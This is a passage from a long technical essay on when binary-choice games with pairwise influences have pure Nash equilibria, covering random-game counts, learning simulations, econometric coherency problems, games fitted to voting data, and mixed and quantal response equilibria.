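A negative growth rate is enough to show that equilibria are rare. Every game with an equilibrium has at least two, so the chance that a game has any is at most half the expected number. At η = −0.5, this bound is less than 5% for 10 players and about 2 in 100 billion for 100 players.

A positive growth rate doesn't mean that equilibria are common, because a small share of games could account for the whole average. For example, suppose again that 100 players form 50 separate pairs, but now with pairwise payoffs, no biases and η = 0.5. Each pair has two equilibria with probability 2/3 and otherwise none, so the expected number for the whole game is (4/3)^50, or about 1.8 million. But the game has an equilibrium only if all 50 pairs do, and the chance of that is (2/3)^50, which is less than 2 in a billion. Games that meet this condition have 2^50 equilibria, or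 about 10^15.

Physicists distinguish two growth rates for this reason. The annealed rate comes from averaging the number of solutions over games and then taking the logarithm. The quenched rate comes from taking the logarithm of each game's number of solutions before averaging, so a few exceptional games have much less influence on it. The formula for g gives the annealed rate. Garnier-Brun and colleagues note that the quenched rate is usually more representative but harder to calculate. The quenched rate also requires care when some games have no solutions, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

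When η is 1, the potential guarantees that every game has an equilibrium. For η between 0 and 1, the formula doesn't determine what share of large games have one. Games in which everyone influences everyone don't split into separate pairs, so the example of the 50 pairs doesn't show that equilibria are rare in them. One way to show that equilibria are reasonably common would be to prove that, as N grows, the average of the squared number of equilibria stays below some constant R times the square of the average number. At least a share 1/R of games would then have an equilibrium.

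Computer counts agree with the calculated averages. Hwang and colleagues drew random weights for values of η from 0 to 1, applied parallel updating to all 2^N profiles of each game, and recorded every fixed point (pure equilibrium) and repeating loop. They did this for 8 to 20 players with normally distributed weights, and for 8 to 32 players when the random numbers behind the weights took only two values. The number of games for each value of η ranged from 100,000 with 14 players to 1,000 with 18 players, where each game has 262,144 profiles.

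In games of this size, changing η still makes only a modest difference. For 18 players, e^(gN) is about 36 at η = 1, 9 at η = 0.5 and 1 at η = 0. The most direct check on growth rates that Hwang and colleagues report is for loops of two profiles. According to their theory, the number of these loops grows at twice the rate g when η is positive. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trace this relation back to *The nature of attractors in an asymmetric spin glass with deterministic dynamics* (Gutfreund, Reger and Young, 1988). In Hwang and colleagues' simulations at η = 0.88, the number of loops already grew at about the predicted rate with fewer than 20 players.

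Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested the formula on larger games of 40 players. They counted solutions to a version of the equations with noisy choices and estimated the growth rate from the average number. At low noise, their estimates were close to the formula and fell to zero as η approached zero. Like the counts by Hwang and colleagues, these estimates use averages over games, so they confirm the annealed rate but don't show what share of games have no equilibrium.

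## Simulations of players who adjust

A game can have a great many pure equilibria that its players never reach. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* treats whether an equilibrium exists and whether players can reach it as separate questions. The answer to the second depends on how the players adjust.

In the earlier example, Ann and Ben want to match each other but start with different choices. If they always move at the same time, they swap choices forever. Without biases, their game has two equilibria, and they would reach one if either player switched alone. They would then stay there, whether they moved together or one at a time.

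### Cycles under parallel updating

A game has finitely many profiles, so players who update in parallel by a fixed rule must eventually return to an earlier profile and then repeat the same loop. When the weights are symmetric, the loop has at most two profiles, so the players either reach an equilibrium or alternate between two profiles, as Ann and Ben do. Goles and Olivos proved this in a 1981 paper in French, and *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) includes an English version of their proof.

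We can't use the potential V to prove this, because V may fall when several players move together. Suppose four housemates each want to avoid all the others, with weights of −1, and three go to the gym in the morning while one goes in the evening. Each of the three would gain by switching alone, so all three switch, while the fourth stays put. All four now go in the evening, and V has fallen from 0 to −6. From then on, all four switch in every round. Goles, Montealegre and colleagues (2023) state in *Dynamical stability of threshold networks over undirected signed graphs* that the corresponding energy never rises under parallel updating, but it does in this example.

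A proof that works compares two successive rounds. Write s_i(t) for player i's choice in round t and f_i(t) for the field that the choices in round t produce, and let

W(t) = Σ_i h_i [s_i(t) + s_i(t−1)] + Σ_i Σ_j J_ij s_i(t) s_j(t−1).

When J_ij = J_ji, the change from one round to the next is

W(t+1) − W(t) = Σ_i [s_i(t+1) − s_i(t−1)] f_i(t).

Player i's choice in round t+1 has the same sign as f_i(t), so each term in the sum is positive if the player's choice differs from the one two rounds earlier and zero if it is the same. W can't rise forever, so eventually everyone repeats their choice from two rounds earlier. The argument still holds when there are ties, because setting sign(0) = +1, for instance, has the same effect as giving every player a tiny positive bias.

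W also limits how long this takes. If 100 players are all linked by weights of 1 or −1 and have no biases, W lies between −9,900 and 9,900 and rises by at least 2 each round, so the players reach an equilibrium or a cycle of two within about 9,900 rounds. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (2015) gives a limit of the same order, N², for networks in which everyone follows the majority of their neighbours. The paper also reports that when groups take turns and the members of each group move together, cycles can have any length, and in some networks the length grows faster than any power of N, even though the weights are symmetric.

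For antisymmetric weights without biases, the same calculation gives

W(t+1) − W(t) = Σ_i [s_i(t+1) + s_i(t−1)] f_i(t).

This time W rises until everyone does the opposite of what they did two rounds earlier. After another two rounds they are back where they started, so if there are no ties, every cycle has exactly four profiles. Matching pennies is the smallest example.

Alternation is possible on almost any network with symmetric weights. Goles and colleagues derive a test for whether a network with weights of 1 and −1 can alternate between two profiles for some choice of biases, and any network with at least one link passes. We can choose two linked players, give everyone else a bias strong enough to make them stubborn, and set the pair's biases to cancel the others' influence. The pair then behaves like Ann and Ben, or like two people who want to avoid each other but keep moving to the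 same place.

Random games between the symmetric and antisymmetric extremes can have much longer cycles. In earlier simulations that Hwang and colleagues review, players who update in parallel mostly end at an equilibrium or in a cycle of two when the symmetry parameter η is above about 0.5. Below that value, the typical cycle length grows exponentially with the number of players. When η is between about 0.33 and 0.5, the number of cycles of two also grows exponentially, but the share of starting profiles that lead to them shrinks towards zero.

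### Learning in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game

Players who respond only to the last round are not very realistic. Garnier-Brun and colleagues gave them a memory, in a game named after the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass. Every pair of players influences each other with random, normally distributed weights, whose variance is of order 1/N so that fields stay the same size as the game grows. Nobody has a bias. Each player keeps a score Q_i for how well +1 has been doing, and updates it after every round:

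Q_i(t+1) = (1 − α) Q_i(t) + α f_i(t).

The parameter α is the rate at which players forget. If α is 0.01, the score is an average over roughly the last 100 rounds. If α is 1, only the last round counts. Without noise, a player chooses +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative, so setting α to 1 gives parallel updating. If everyone's choices stop changing, the scores approach the fields, so those choices form a pure equilibrium whatever the value of α.

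Memory can break the deadlock between Ann and Ben. Suppose their weights are 1, α is 0.1, and their scores start at 0.5 and −0.9.

| Round | Ann's score | Ben's score | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.90 | +1, −1 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.71 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | 0.22 | −0.54 | +1, −1 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −0.39 | +1, −1 |
| 4 | −0.02 | −0.25 | −1, −1 |

Ann's score crosses zero first, and she goes home while Ben is still there. Both then want to stay. If they had started at 0.5 and −0.5, their scores would have crossed zero in the same round and they would have missed each other again. In a large random game such coincidences are unlikely, which is one reason to expect a long memory to help.

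Garnier-Brun and colleagues control how far influence is mutual with an asymmetry parameter ε. They draw a symmetric matrix S and an antisymmetric matrix A at random, with the same variance, and set

J_ij = (1 − ε/2) S_ij + (ε/2) A_ij.

The weights are symmetric at ε = 0, independent at ε = 1 and antisymmetric at ε = 2. In terms of the symmetry parameter,

η = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε²/2).

The relation is far from a straight line. At ε = 0.5, a quarter of the way to antisymmetry, η is still 0.8.

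Most of the simulations had 256 players, though some had as few as 32 and others as many as 1,024. The results for parallel updating average over 128 combinations of random weights and starting points, and those on how memory affects convergence average over 200. This is roughly what happened without noise in games of up to about 200 players:

| ε | η | No memory (α = 1) | Long memory (small α) |
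|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 1 to 0.38 | cycles of two | equilibria |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.38 to −0.38 | chaos | mostly chaos, some equilibria |
| 1.2 to 2 | −0.38 to −1 | cycles of four | longer cycles, often inexact |

Chaos here means that players have definite intentions in every round, but these keep changing without any visible pattern. The boundaries are approximate. Garnier-Brun and colleagues place the first at ε ≈ 0.8, or η ≈ 0.38, a little lower than the 0.5 in the review by Hwang and colleagues.

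In the cycles of two, about half of the players kept the same choice and the other half switched every round. As α fell from 1, equilibria soon replaced these cycles. In the bottom row, memory lengthens the cycles but doesn't remove them. Their length grows in proportion to 1/√α, so remembering a hundred times as many rounds makes a cycle only about ten times as long. Garnier-Brun and colleagues expected the length to grow in proportion to 1/α, and have only a rough argument for why it doesn't.

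With symmetric weights and a long memory, the players reach an unusually good equilibrium. Their average payoff approaches about 1.40 as the game grows, an estimate that Garnier-Brun and colleagues extrapolated from several game sizes at α = 0.01. The best possible average is about 1.53, and a typical equilibrium gives about 1.01. Players who learn therefore get about 92% of the maximum, compared with 66% at an equilibrium picked at random. The average payoff in a symmetric game without biases is 2V/N, so the potential V that the players reach is also about 92% of its maximum.

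Which players do well is unpredictable. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues ran the same game from two different starting points, the correlation between players' payoffs in the two runs went to zero as the number of players grew. A little noise in the players' choices raised the average payoff further, because it let them leave poor equilibria. But it also kept them from settling permanently. They stayed near one profile for a long time and then moved to a very different one, and these stays grew longer as the game went on.

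### Convergence times

The symmetric case, where η is 1, is also special in how quickly players reach their final loop. According to Hwang and colleagues, under parallel updating of random games, the number of rounds this takes grows like a power of N when η is 1, but exponentially for any η below 1. If the time were e^(0.05N) rounds, for example, a game with 100 players would need about 150 rounds, and one with 1,000 players about 5 × 10^21 rounds.

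Whether players reach an equilibrium can therefore depend on whether we first let the time or the number of players go to infinity. If we fix the number of players and wait long enough, parallel updating must end at an equilibrium or in a loop. If we fix the number of rounds and keep adding players, they run out of time before reaching either. Garnier-Brun and colleagues consider the second case more relevant to an economy, where the number of firms far exceeds the number of chances any firm has to revise its decisions.

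They simulated both situations, running games of 64 and 128 players for 100 million rounds and games of 256 to 1,024 players for 5 million. With parallel updating and ε between about 0.5 and 0.8, two-round cycles persisted in games with fewer than about 200 players. In larger games, the players did not return exactly to their choices from two rounds earlier.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied the limit of infinitely many players using dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the population with one representative player whose random influences match those in the full population statistically. In this limit, players reach a true equilibrium or a cycle between two profiles in finite time only if the weights are exactly symmetric. They come close in slightly asymmetric games. At ε = 0.4 (η = 0.88), players with a very long memory stay near one profile, and only about one in 400 makes a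 different choice at two widely separated times. Above a calculated threshold of about ε = 0.47 (η near 0.82), their choices eventually retain no trace of the starting profile.

**A simulation that fails to settle doesn't prove that the game has no pure equilibrium.** The players may have entered a loop that misses every equilibrium, or they may need more time. At ε = 1, where the weights are independent, a third to a half of large games have an equilibrium. Simulated games of 128 players with these weights stayed chaotic under parallel updating, but some runs settled with α = 0.1. For the runs that didn't settle, we can't tell from the simulation whether the game has an equilibrium.

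A noiseless run that stops is much more informative than one that doesn't, because we can compute the N fields and confirm that the final profile is an equilibrium. To show that a game has none, we need a proof or an exhaustive search like the one Hwang and colleagues made of their small games.

### Probabilities, biases and forgetting

In July 2026, Chan and Galla published a study of the same game with two main changes. They added random biases, and they had players learn from averages over many rounds between updates. Their players therefore respond to the probabilities of others' choices, whereas those of Garnier-Brun and colleagues respond to the actual choices.

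Chan and Galla's learning rule also adds each new payoff at full strength, without multiplying it by α. This seems a minor difference, but it changes what forgetting does. Players with a long memory accumulate large scores and choose almost deterministically, while forgetful players have small scores and choose nearly at random. If β measures how strongly choices respond to scores, the outcome depends on the ratio λ = α/β. Let D_i be the payoff advantage of +1 over −1 for player i, given how often the others choose each option. When learning comes to rest, player i's average choice is

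m_i = tanh(D_i / 2λ).

So λ acts as a noise level. The resting points are mixed strategies and in general aren't Nash equilibria, because players sometimes choose the option they know to be worse.

For each combination of settings, Chan and Galla generated 20 games of 100 players and started each from 40 different points, allowing up to 50,000 steps. They counted a run as settled if the players' strategies moved by less than one part in a million over five steps in a row. The outcomes fell into three groups:

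- When λ was large, nearly all games had a single resting point, which the players reached from every start.
- When λ was small and η was positive, games mostly had several resting points.
- When λ was small and η was negative, the players mostly never settled.

Without biases, the theoretical boundary of the first group is λ = (1 + η)/2, in units where the weights have a variance of 1/(N − 1). At η = −0.5, the boundary is 0.25. In Chan and Galla's examples with that η, the players settled at λ = 0.3 and kept fluctuating at λ = 0.1. With biases typically half as large as the combined influence the other players could have, the players also settled at λ = 0.2. Biases make learning more stable because they hold players to their favourite options.

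Chan and Galla found that forgetting quickly helps players settle, while Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that it produces cycles. These results are compatible because forgetting works differently in the two models. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' model, α changes how many rounds the players average over but not the size of their scores. In Chan and Galla's model, faster forgetting also makes players' choices more random, and players who choose nearly at random give each other little to react to.

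For the same reason, we can infer little about pure equilibria from a single resting point. In a symmetric game without biases, when λ is above 1, every player ends up choosing each option with probability 1/2, even though large games of this kind have exponentially many pure equilibria on average.

Chan and Galla also studied a version in which some players decide only whether to take part, and the rest always take part. Raising the payoff the first group required made learning more stable, because its members took part less often. Enlarging that group could first destabilise learning and then stabilise it again.

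### One move at a time in random games

Sequential updating keeps players from switching past each other, and with symmetric weights it always stops. In other games it can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Amiet and colleagues studied how often this happens in the benchmark where all payoffs are independent. At each step, they pick a player at random from those who would gain by switching, and that player switches.

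The players fail to reach an equilibrium exactly when they enter a trap, which is a set of profiles in which profitable switches lead from any profile to any other but never out of the set. A trap has at least four profiles. A pairwise game can have both traps and equilibria. For example, in the earlier game with two trios of conformists, a seventh conformist and a rebel, the players are in a trap whenever the trios disagree.

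In the benchmark, whether players reach an equilibrium depends on the probability that a player's two options give equal payoffs. If there are no ties, about 37% of large games have no equilibrium. Amiet and colleagues proved that if the tie probability is above zero and below 2^(3/4) − 1, or about 0.68, the chance of reaching an equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of players grows. The upper limit is a condition of their proof, so players may also reach an equilibrium when ties are more likely than that.

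If the tie probability is positive but below one half, profitable switches from a fixed starting profile can lead to every equilibrium in nearly all large games. Above one half, the number of unreachable equilibria grows without limit as games get larger. At one half, the chance that at least one equilibrium is unreachable is at least 63% in the limit, but players still almost always end at an equilibrium because one half is below 0.68.

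These thresholds don't apply to pairwise games, where a player's best responses in different profiles aren't independent. A conflict like the one between the seventh conformist and the rebel can therefore persist across many profiles.

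## Evidence from data on interdependent decisions

Data on decisions usually record what people chose but not their payoffs. Researchers have to estimate the biases and weights from the choices, which requires a prediction from the game for every set of biases the players might have. For some biases there may be no pure equilibrium, so existence matters even to researchers who only want to measure how strongly people influence one another.

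### Probabilities that don't add up to one

Econometricians usually split a player's bias into a part that depends on recorded facts, such as income, and a random shock that only the players know. For any given weights, they can then calculate the probability that each profile is an equilibrium and compare it with how often that profile occurs in the data.

Suppose Ann wants to match Ben, with J_12 = 1, and Ben wants to differ from Ann, with J_21 = −1. Their biases are independent standard normal variables. By the two-player rule, there is no pure equilibrium when both biases lie between −1 and 1. Each bias falls in that range with probability 0.683, so **the game has no pure equilibrium with probability 0.683², or about 47%**.

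The profile (+1, +1) is an equilibrium if h_1 ≥ −1 and h_2 ≥ 1, which happens with probability 0.841 × 0.159, or 13.3%. Each of the other three profiles has the same probability of being an equilibrium. The last column of the table gives the probabilities when Ann and Ben each want to avoid the other.

| Profile | Weights 1 and −1 | Both weights −1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| +1, −1 | 13.3% | 70.8% |
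| −1, +1 | 13.3% | 70.8% |
| −1, −1 | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| Total | 53.4% | 146.6% |

The first total falls short of 100% by the probability that there is no equilibrium. The second exceeds 100% by the same amount, because the game now has two equilibria when both biases lie between −1 and 1. Neither column is a probability distribution over outcomes, so a researcher can't use either to calculate how likely the data are.

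Econometricians call this the coherency problem. James Heckman in 1978, and Christian Gourieroux, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Alain Monfort in 1980, derived conditions under which systems of this kind have exactly one solution for every value of the shocks. For two binary choices that may affect each other directly, the condition is J_12 J_21 = 0. If both weights differ from zero and the shocks can take any value, some biases lead to no equilibrium or to two. In 2003, Elie Tamer distinguished incoherent models, which sometimes have no solution, from incomplete models, which sometimes have several, and later studies of games follow this distinction, according to *The Anatomy of Dependence in Multivariate Ordered Choice* (2022).

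### Ways to restore a prediction

The condition J_12 J_21 = 0 means that at least one player ignores the other. This solves the problem but rules out mutual influence, which is often what the researcher wants to measure.

Assuming an order of moves also gives a unique prediction, apart from ties. Suppose both biases lie between −1 and 1. If Ann chooses first and Ben sees her choice, he does the opposite, so she follows her own bias and they choose differently. If Ben chooses first and Ann sees his choice, she copies him, so he follows his own bias and they make the same choice. The researcher therefore has to know who moved first and assume that this person couldn't reconsider.

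The most common remedy is to restrict the signs of the weights. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied firms that decide whether to enter a market, where a competitor's entry never raises a firm's profit. Both weights are then zero or negative, so a two-firm game always has a pure equilibrium. It may have two such equilibria, but they usually differ only in which firm enters. In the last column of the table, exactly one firm enters with probability 95%, whichever equilibrium the firms play. The model therefore gives a proper distribution for the number of entrants, but not for which firm enters.

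With three or more firms, negative weights do not guarantee a pure equilibrium. If each of three firms loses more to one competitor than to the other, there may be no pure equilibrium, as with the housemates in the near-symmetric triangle.

Tamer, and later Federico Ciliberto and Tamer, used bounds instead of predicting a single outcome, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. The probability that a profile occurs is at least the probability that it is the only equilibrium, and at most the probability that it is an equilibrium. In the last column, the first firm enters alone with a probability between 24.2% and 70.8%. The researcher keeps every set of weights whose bounds are consistent with the data and doesn't need to assume how firms choose between two equilibria.

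Bounds deal with incompleteness but not with incoherence. With weights of 1 and −1, the upper bounds add up to only 53.4%. Observed frequencies always add up to 100%, so no data can satisfy these bounds, and a researcher who assumes pure equilibria will always reject these weights. In practice, researchers usually rule out such weights before looking at the data. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) assumes that both weights in its two-player game are zero or negative and adds that two positive weights work similarly. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the same assumption in its two-player example. Neither case covers Ann and Ben, whose weights have opposite signs.

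Mixed strategies do cover the cases where Ann and Ben have no pure equilibrium. Each must then choose at random in a way that leaves the other indifferent. Ann chooses +1 with probability (1 + h_2)/2 and Ben with probability (1 − h_1)/2. Averaging over the biases in these cases adds 11.7% to each profile, bringing each to 25%. But a researcher then has to believe that people randomize this way, and the extra equilibria can complicate estimation. For example, the method in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) leaves the choice between pure equilibria open but doesn't apply directly to mixed ones.

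A weaker assumption is that players choose only rationalizable options, those they could justify with some reasonable belief about the other player. This assumption always allows at least one outcome, but its predictions are much vaguer. When Ann and Ben have no pure equilibrium, it allows all four outcomes, so each has a probability between 13% and 60%. *Identification and estimation of multinomial choice models with latent special covariates* (2018) points out that results derived this way also hold for pure and mixed equilibria, since every equilibrium uses only rationalizable options.

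### How data could reveal a conflict

If Ann and Ben play mixed strategies when their game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, all four profiles are equally common, as they would be if the two ignored each other. Outcome frequencies alone therefore can't show that one wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ.

A factor that shifts only one player's bias can show whether the other player responds to that player's choice. Suppose a band Ann likes plays at the party on some nights, which raises her average bias from 0 to 1 and makes no difference to Ben. If he ignored her, he would still go on 50% of those nights. If he wants to avoid her, he goes on only 29% of them, assuming that they randomize when there is no pure equilibrium. If we instead discard the nights without a pure equilibrium, the figure is 26%, so the estimates also depend on how we treat those nights.

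*Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (2020) works out when data can refute or confirm the assumption that two firms play a pure-strategy equilibrium, with a weaker form of rationality as the alternative. Both interaction weights in its model are zero or negative, so a pure equilibrium always exists. The test concerns only whether the firms play one, and a finding that they don't would not answer the question of when pure equilibria exist.

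### Behaviour among school pupils

Soetevent and Kooreman (2007), in *A discrete-choice model with social interactions*, applied a game of this type to teenagers in almost 500 classes at 70 schools. They used simulation to estimate how classmates affected one another's decisions to play truant, smoke, own a mobile phone or a moped, and ask their parents' permission for purchases.

In the baseline model, classmates had a strong effect on truancy, a somewhat weaker effect on smoking and on phone and moped ownership, and no effect on asking permission. Pupils generally responded much more to classmates of their own gender than to other classmates.

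If every pupil in a class puts the same weight on every classmate, the weights are symmetric and a pure equilibrium exists whether that weight is positive or negative. If the weights depend on gender, there are four: boys on boys, boys on girls, girls on boys and girls on girls. When the two cross-gender weights have the same sign, we can rescale the payoffs to make all the weights symmetric. When one of them is zero, we can first find an equilibrium among the gender that ignores the other, then solve for the other gender given those choices. So a pure equilibrium can fail to exist only if boys want to match girls while girls want to differ from boys, or the reverse. A researcher can guarantee existence by ruling out this case, without restricting the weights within each gender.

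The estimates are less secure than they appear in the baseline model. Pupils at the same school may behave alike because they share teachers, rules and a neighbourhood. When Soetevent and Kooreman allowed each school its own effect on behaviour, all the social effects became statistically insignificant except that of same-gender classmates on truancy.

### Games learned from votes

Other studies fit a whole network of weights to voting records. In the models above, outcomes vary mainly because biases differ between classes or markets. The voting models use the same biases and weights for every vote and treat most of the variation in outcomes as movement between the equilibria of a single game.

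This approach needs a way to avoid a useless answer. If all biases and weights are zero, everyone is always indifferent, so every possible vote is an equilibrium. Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, therefore assume that with some probability the players pick one of the game's pure equilibria, all equally likely, and otherwise one of the remaining profiles, also all equally likely. Let p be the share of observed votes that are equilibria, and π the share of all 2^N profiles that are. With the best choice of the mixing probability, the average log-likelihood of a vote is

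p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π)) − N log 2.

A game scores well if its equilibria include many of the observed votes and few other profiles. Calculating π means counting equilibria, which is #P-complete, so Honorio and Ortiz use approximations. The simplest uses logistic regression to predict each player's vote from everyone else's. The regression coefficients serve as the game's weights, and the constant serves as the player's bias. A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero.

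Irfan and Ortiz applied a related regression to 971 decisions by the nine US Supreme Court justices who served together from 1994 to 2004. They coded a justice who sided with the majority as +1 and one who dissented as −1. In the fitted game, 589 of the 971 votes, or 61%, are pure equilibria. Two patterns account for most of these. The justices were unanimous 438 times, and the same five outvoted the other four 85 times. Of the other 448 votes, only 66, or 15%, are equilibria.

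The negative weights in this game occur only between members of different groups, which are the conservative justices, the liberal justices and Anthony Kennedy, whom Irfan and Ortiz classed as a moderate. These weights are hard to interpret, however, because +1 in the coding means that a justice joined the winning side, whatever its position.

The games fitted to the US Senate have 100 players. The game for the 101st Congress has 936 nonzero weights and 143,601 pure equilibria, and the game for the 110th has 762 nonzero weights and 310,608 pure equilibria. A method that splits the network into parts took about seven hours on a desktop computer to find all the equilibria of the second game. Even in that game, only about one in 4 × 10^24 of the possible combinations of votes is an equilibrium.

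Irfan and Ortiz looked for small groups of influential senators whose votes leave only one possible equilibrium. For a unanimous yes, they found groups of five senators in the 101st Congress, six in the 110th and ten in the 112th, which they consider consistent with growing polarization. They also fixed some of the votes and let the other senators switch to best responses. The negative weights could have made this process cycle endlessly, but no cycles occurred.

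### Why the fitted games have equilibria

These counts are not evidence that real senators play a game with a pure equilibrium, because Honorio and Ortiz's model gives a game without one the lowest possible likelihood. They note that they can simply require at least one equilibrium. A good fit also requires many equilibria, because a single game has to account for many different votes.

The regressions push in the same direction. With two players and no penalty, both regressions give the same weight,

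J = ½ log [P(+,+) P(−,−) / (P(+,−) P(−,+))],

where P(+,−) is the share of observations in which the first player chooses +1 and the second −1. Swapping the players doesn't change this formula, so the fitted weights are always symmetric and the fitted game always has a pure equilibrium. If two people play matching pennies by tossing their coins, all four profiles are equally common and both weights come out as zero. With more players, the two weights in a pair can differ, but both reflect how often those two players agree once we allow for the others, so they will usually have the same sign.

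The fitted weights also don't show who influences whom. Honorio and Ortiz give three games without biases whose only pure equilibria are everyone choosing +1 and everyone choosing −1. In one, player 2 copies player 1 and player 3 copies player 2. In another, players 2 and 3 both copy player 1, and in the third, everyone wants to match everyone else. All three games have the same likelihood in their model, so the data can't distinguish between them.

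Honorio and Ortiz accept this because they want to recover the equilibria, not the individual weights. Later work shows that regression can recover the equilibria under suitable conditions. In simulations, the method in *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) recovers the exact set of equilibria for large classes of games. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* proves that if at most k others influence each player, the number of observations needed grows no faster than k² log N. These results assume that the game has equilibria and that the data reflect them.

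The 382 Supreme Court votes outside the fitted equilibria don't show that no equilibrium exists, either. They could be what the model counts as mistakes, or the justices' biases could have differed between cases, such as a tax case and a free-speech case. **A method that treats observed choices as equilibria assumes that equilibria exist, so it cannot test whether they do.** A test would have to estimate the two weights in a pair separately, using changes that affect only one player at a time, and allow the weights to have opposite signs.

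## What remains when no pure equilibrium exists

A game without a pure equilibrium still has solutions of a weaker kind. We can let players randomise, add noise to their payoffs, or ignore small gains from switching. Solutions with randomisation or noise exist for all biases and weights. If we ignore small gains instead, whether a solution exists depends on how large a gain we ignore.

### Mixed equilibria

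Suppose each player chooses at random, independently of the others. Let m_i be player i's average choice, which is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. It is 1 for someone who always chooses +1 and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. The field is a weighted sum of the others' choices, so its average depends only on their average choices:

E_i = h_i + Σ_j J_ij m_j.

Player i's expected payoff is m_i E_i. The best m_i is therefore 1 if the expected field is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the expected field is zero, every m_i is equally good. **A player who randomises in equilibrium must therefore have an expected field of exactly zero.**

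For example, suppose Ann wants to match Ben, with weight 1, and has a bias of 0.5 towards going to the party. Ben has no bias and wants to avoid Ann, with weight −1. This is matching pennies with a bias, and it has no pure equilibrium because Ann's bias is smaller than her weight. Both must randomise, so

0.5 + m_Ben = 0 and −m_Ann = 0.

Ann goes with probability 50%, and Ben goes with probability 25%. Ben stays away just often enough to cancel Ann's liking for parties, which has no effect on how often she goes.

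Now add Cara, who has a bias of 0.2 and wants to match Ben with weight 1. Her expected field is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so she always stays home. On nights when Ben goes, she would have preferred to go too.

In larger games, we first have to guess who always chooses +1, who always chooses −1 and who randomises. Each randomising player then adds one linear equation and one unknown average. A solution is an equilibrium if these averages lie between −1 and 1 and the other players' expected fields have the right signs. There are 3^N possible guesses, so this method is practical only for small games.

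If no player has a bias, there is a mixed equilibrium in which everyone chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. Every player's expected field is then zero whatever the weights, so each is indifferent between the actions. Nash's theorem is therefore trivial in this case, and the equilibrium it guarantees may carry no information about who influences whom.

With biases, even an approximate mixed equilibrium can be hard to find. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (Goldberg and Katzman, 2022) builds on an earlier proof that finding one is PPAD-complete for pairwise games with two options. The standard PPAD problem concerns an enormous network of one-way links, in which every point has at most one link in and one link out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but following the path can take exponentially many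 steps. Because a mixed equilibrium also always exists, there is no yes-or-no question to decide, so the problem's difficulty is measured by PPAD-completeness rather than NP-completeness.

### Noise in the payoffs

In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose the better option most of the time, but not always. Leonidov and colleagues derive this behaviour from private shocks. Each player receives a random addition to the payoff from each option, drawn from the same distribution for both options, and only that player knows the amounts. Player i chooses +1 when the shock to −1 exceeds the shock to +1 by less than 2E_i. If F is the distribution function of this difference, the average choice is

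m_i = 2F(2E_i) − 1.

The game is in a quantal response equilibrium when these equations hold for everyone, so that players' expectations about one another are correct. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, the equations become

m_i = tanh(β(h_i + Σ_j J_ij m_j)).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A larger β means less noise, and as β grows, the curve approaches the sign function.

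The equations always have a solution because their right-hand sides are continuous. Together, the right-hand sides turn any list of N averages between −1 and 1 into another such list. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so some list is mapped to itself, whatever the biases and weights. The theorem doesn't apply to the sign function, which is discontinuous. In matching pennies without biases, the sign equations reduce to s = −sign(s), which neither s = 1 nor s = −1 satisfies. The right-hand side jumps from +1 to −1 as s passes zero, whereas a smooth version passes through the values in between.

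The solution is also unique if there is enough noise that β Σ_j |J_ij| is below 1 for every player. Given two solutions, let D be the largest difference between any player's averages in them. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so if D were positive, applying the equations to both solutions would give averages that differ by less than D for every player. But the equations leave both solutions unchanged, so D must be zero.

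### When more solutions appear

Leonidov and colleagues work out what happens when everyone influences everyone else with weight J/N and has the same bias H. In a large population, all players then have the same expected field, and a single equation is enough:

m = 2F(2H + 2Jm) − 1.

Without a bias, m = 0 is always a solution. Whether there are others depends on how steeply the right-hand side rises. Its slope at m = 0 is 4J f(0), where f, without a subscript, is the probability density of the difference between the two shocks. For positive J, the slope is never larger than this, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution has its highest density at zero.

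If 4J f(0) is below 1, the right-hand side stays below m for every positive m, so coin tossing is the only solution. If 4J f(0) is above 1, the right-hand side is greater than m when m is small and positive, but it can't exceed 1, so the two must be equal at some larger m. This adds a solution in which most people choose +1 and a mirror image in which most choose −1. If J is negative, the right-hand side falls as m rises, so there is only one solution at any noise level.

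For Gumbel shocks, f(0) is β/4 and the threshold is βJ = 1. At βJ = 2, the solutions are 0 and about ±0.96, and at the two nonzero solutions about 98% of people make the same choice. For normal shocks, Leonidov and colleagues find a threshold that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.13J.

A bias favours one of the two near-unanimous solutions and, if large enough, eliminates the other. With Gumbel shocks and βJ = 2, three solutions exist when |H| is below about 0.27J. This limit rises towards J as the noise vanishes, matching the noiseless game, where a large population can be unanimous for either option if |H| is below J.

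Leonidov and colleagues also use an approximation for random networks in which every link has weight J. The threshold for 4J f(0) is then the average number of neighbours divided by the average of that number squared. It is 0.25 if every player has four neighbours, but 0.16 if half the players have one neighbour and half have seven. Uneven networks can therefore have several solutions at noise levels that would leave only one in an even network.

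### As the noise vanishes

For Ann and Ben, with her bias of 0.5, the equations with Gumbel shocks have these solutions:

| β | Ann goes | Ben goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 55.2% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 25.0% |
| No noise | 50% | 25% |

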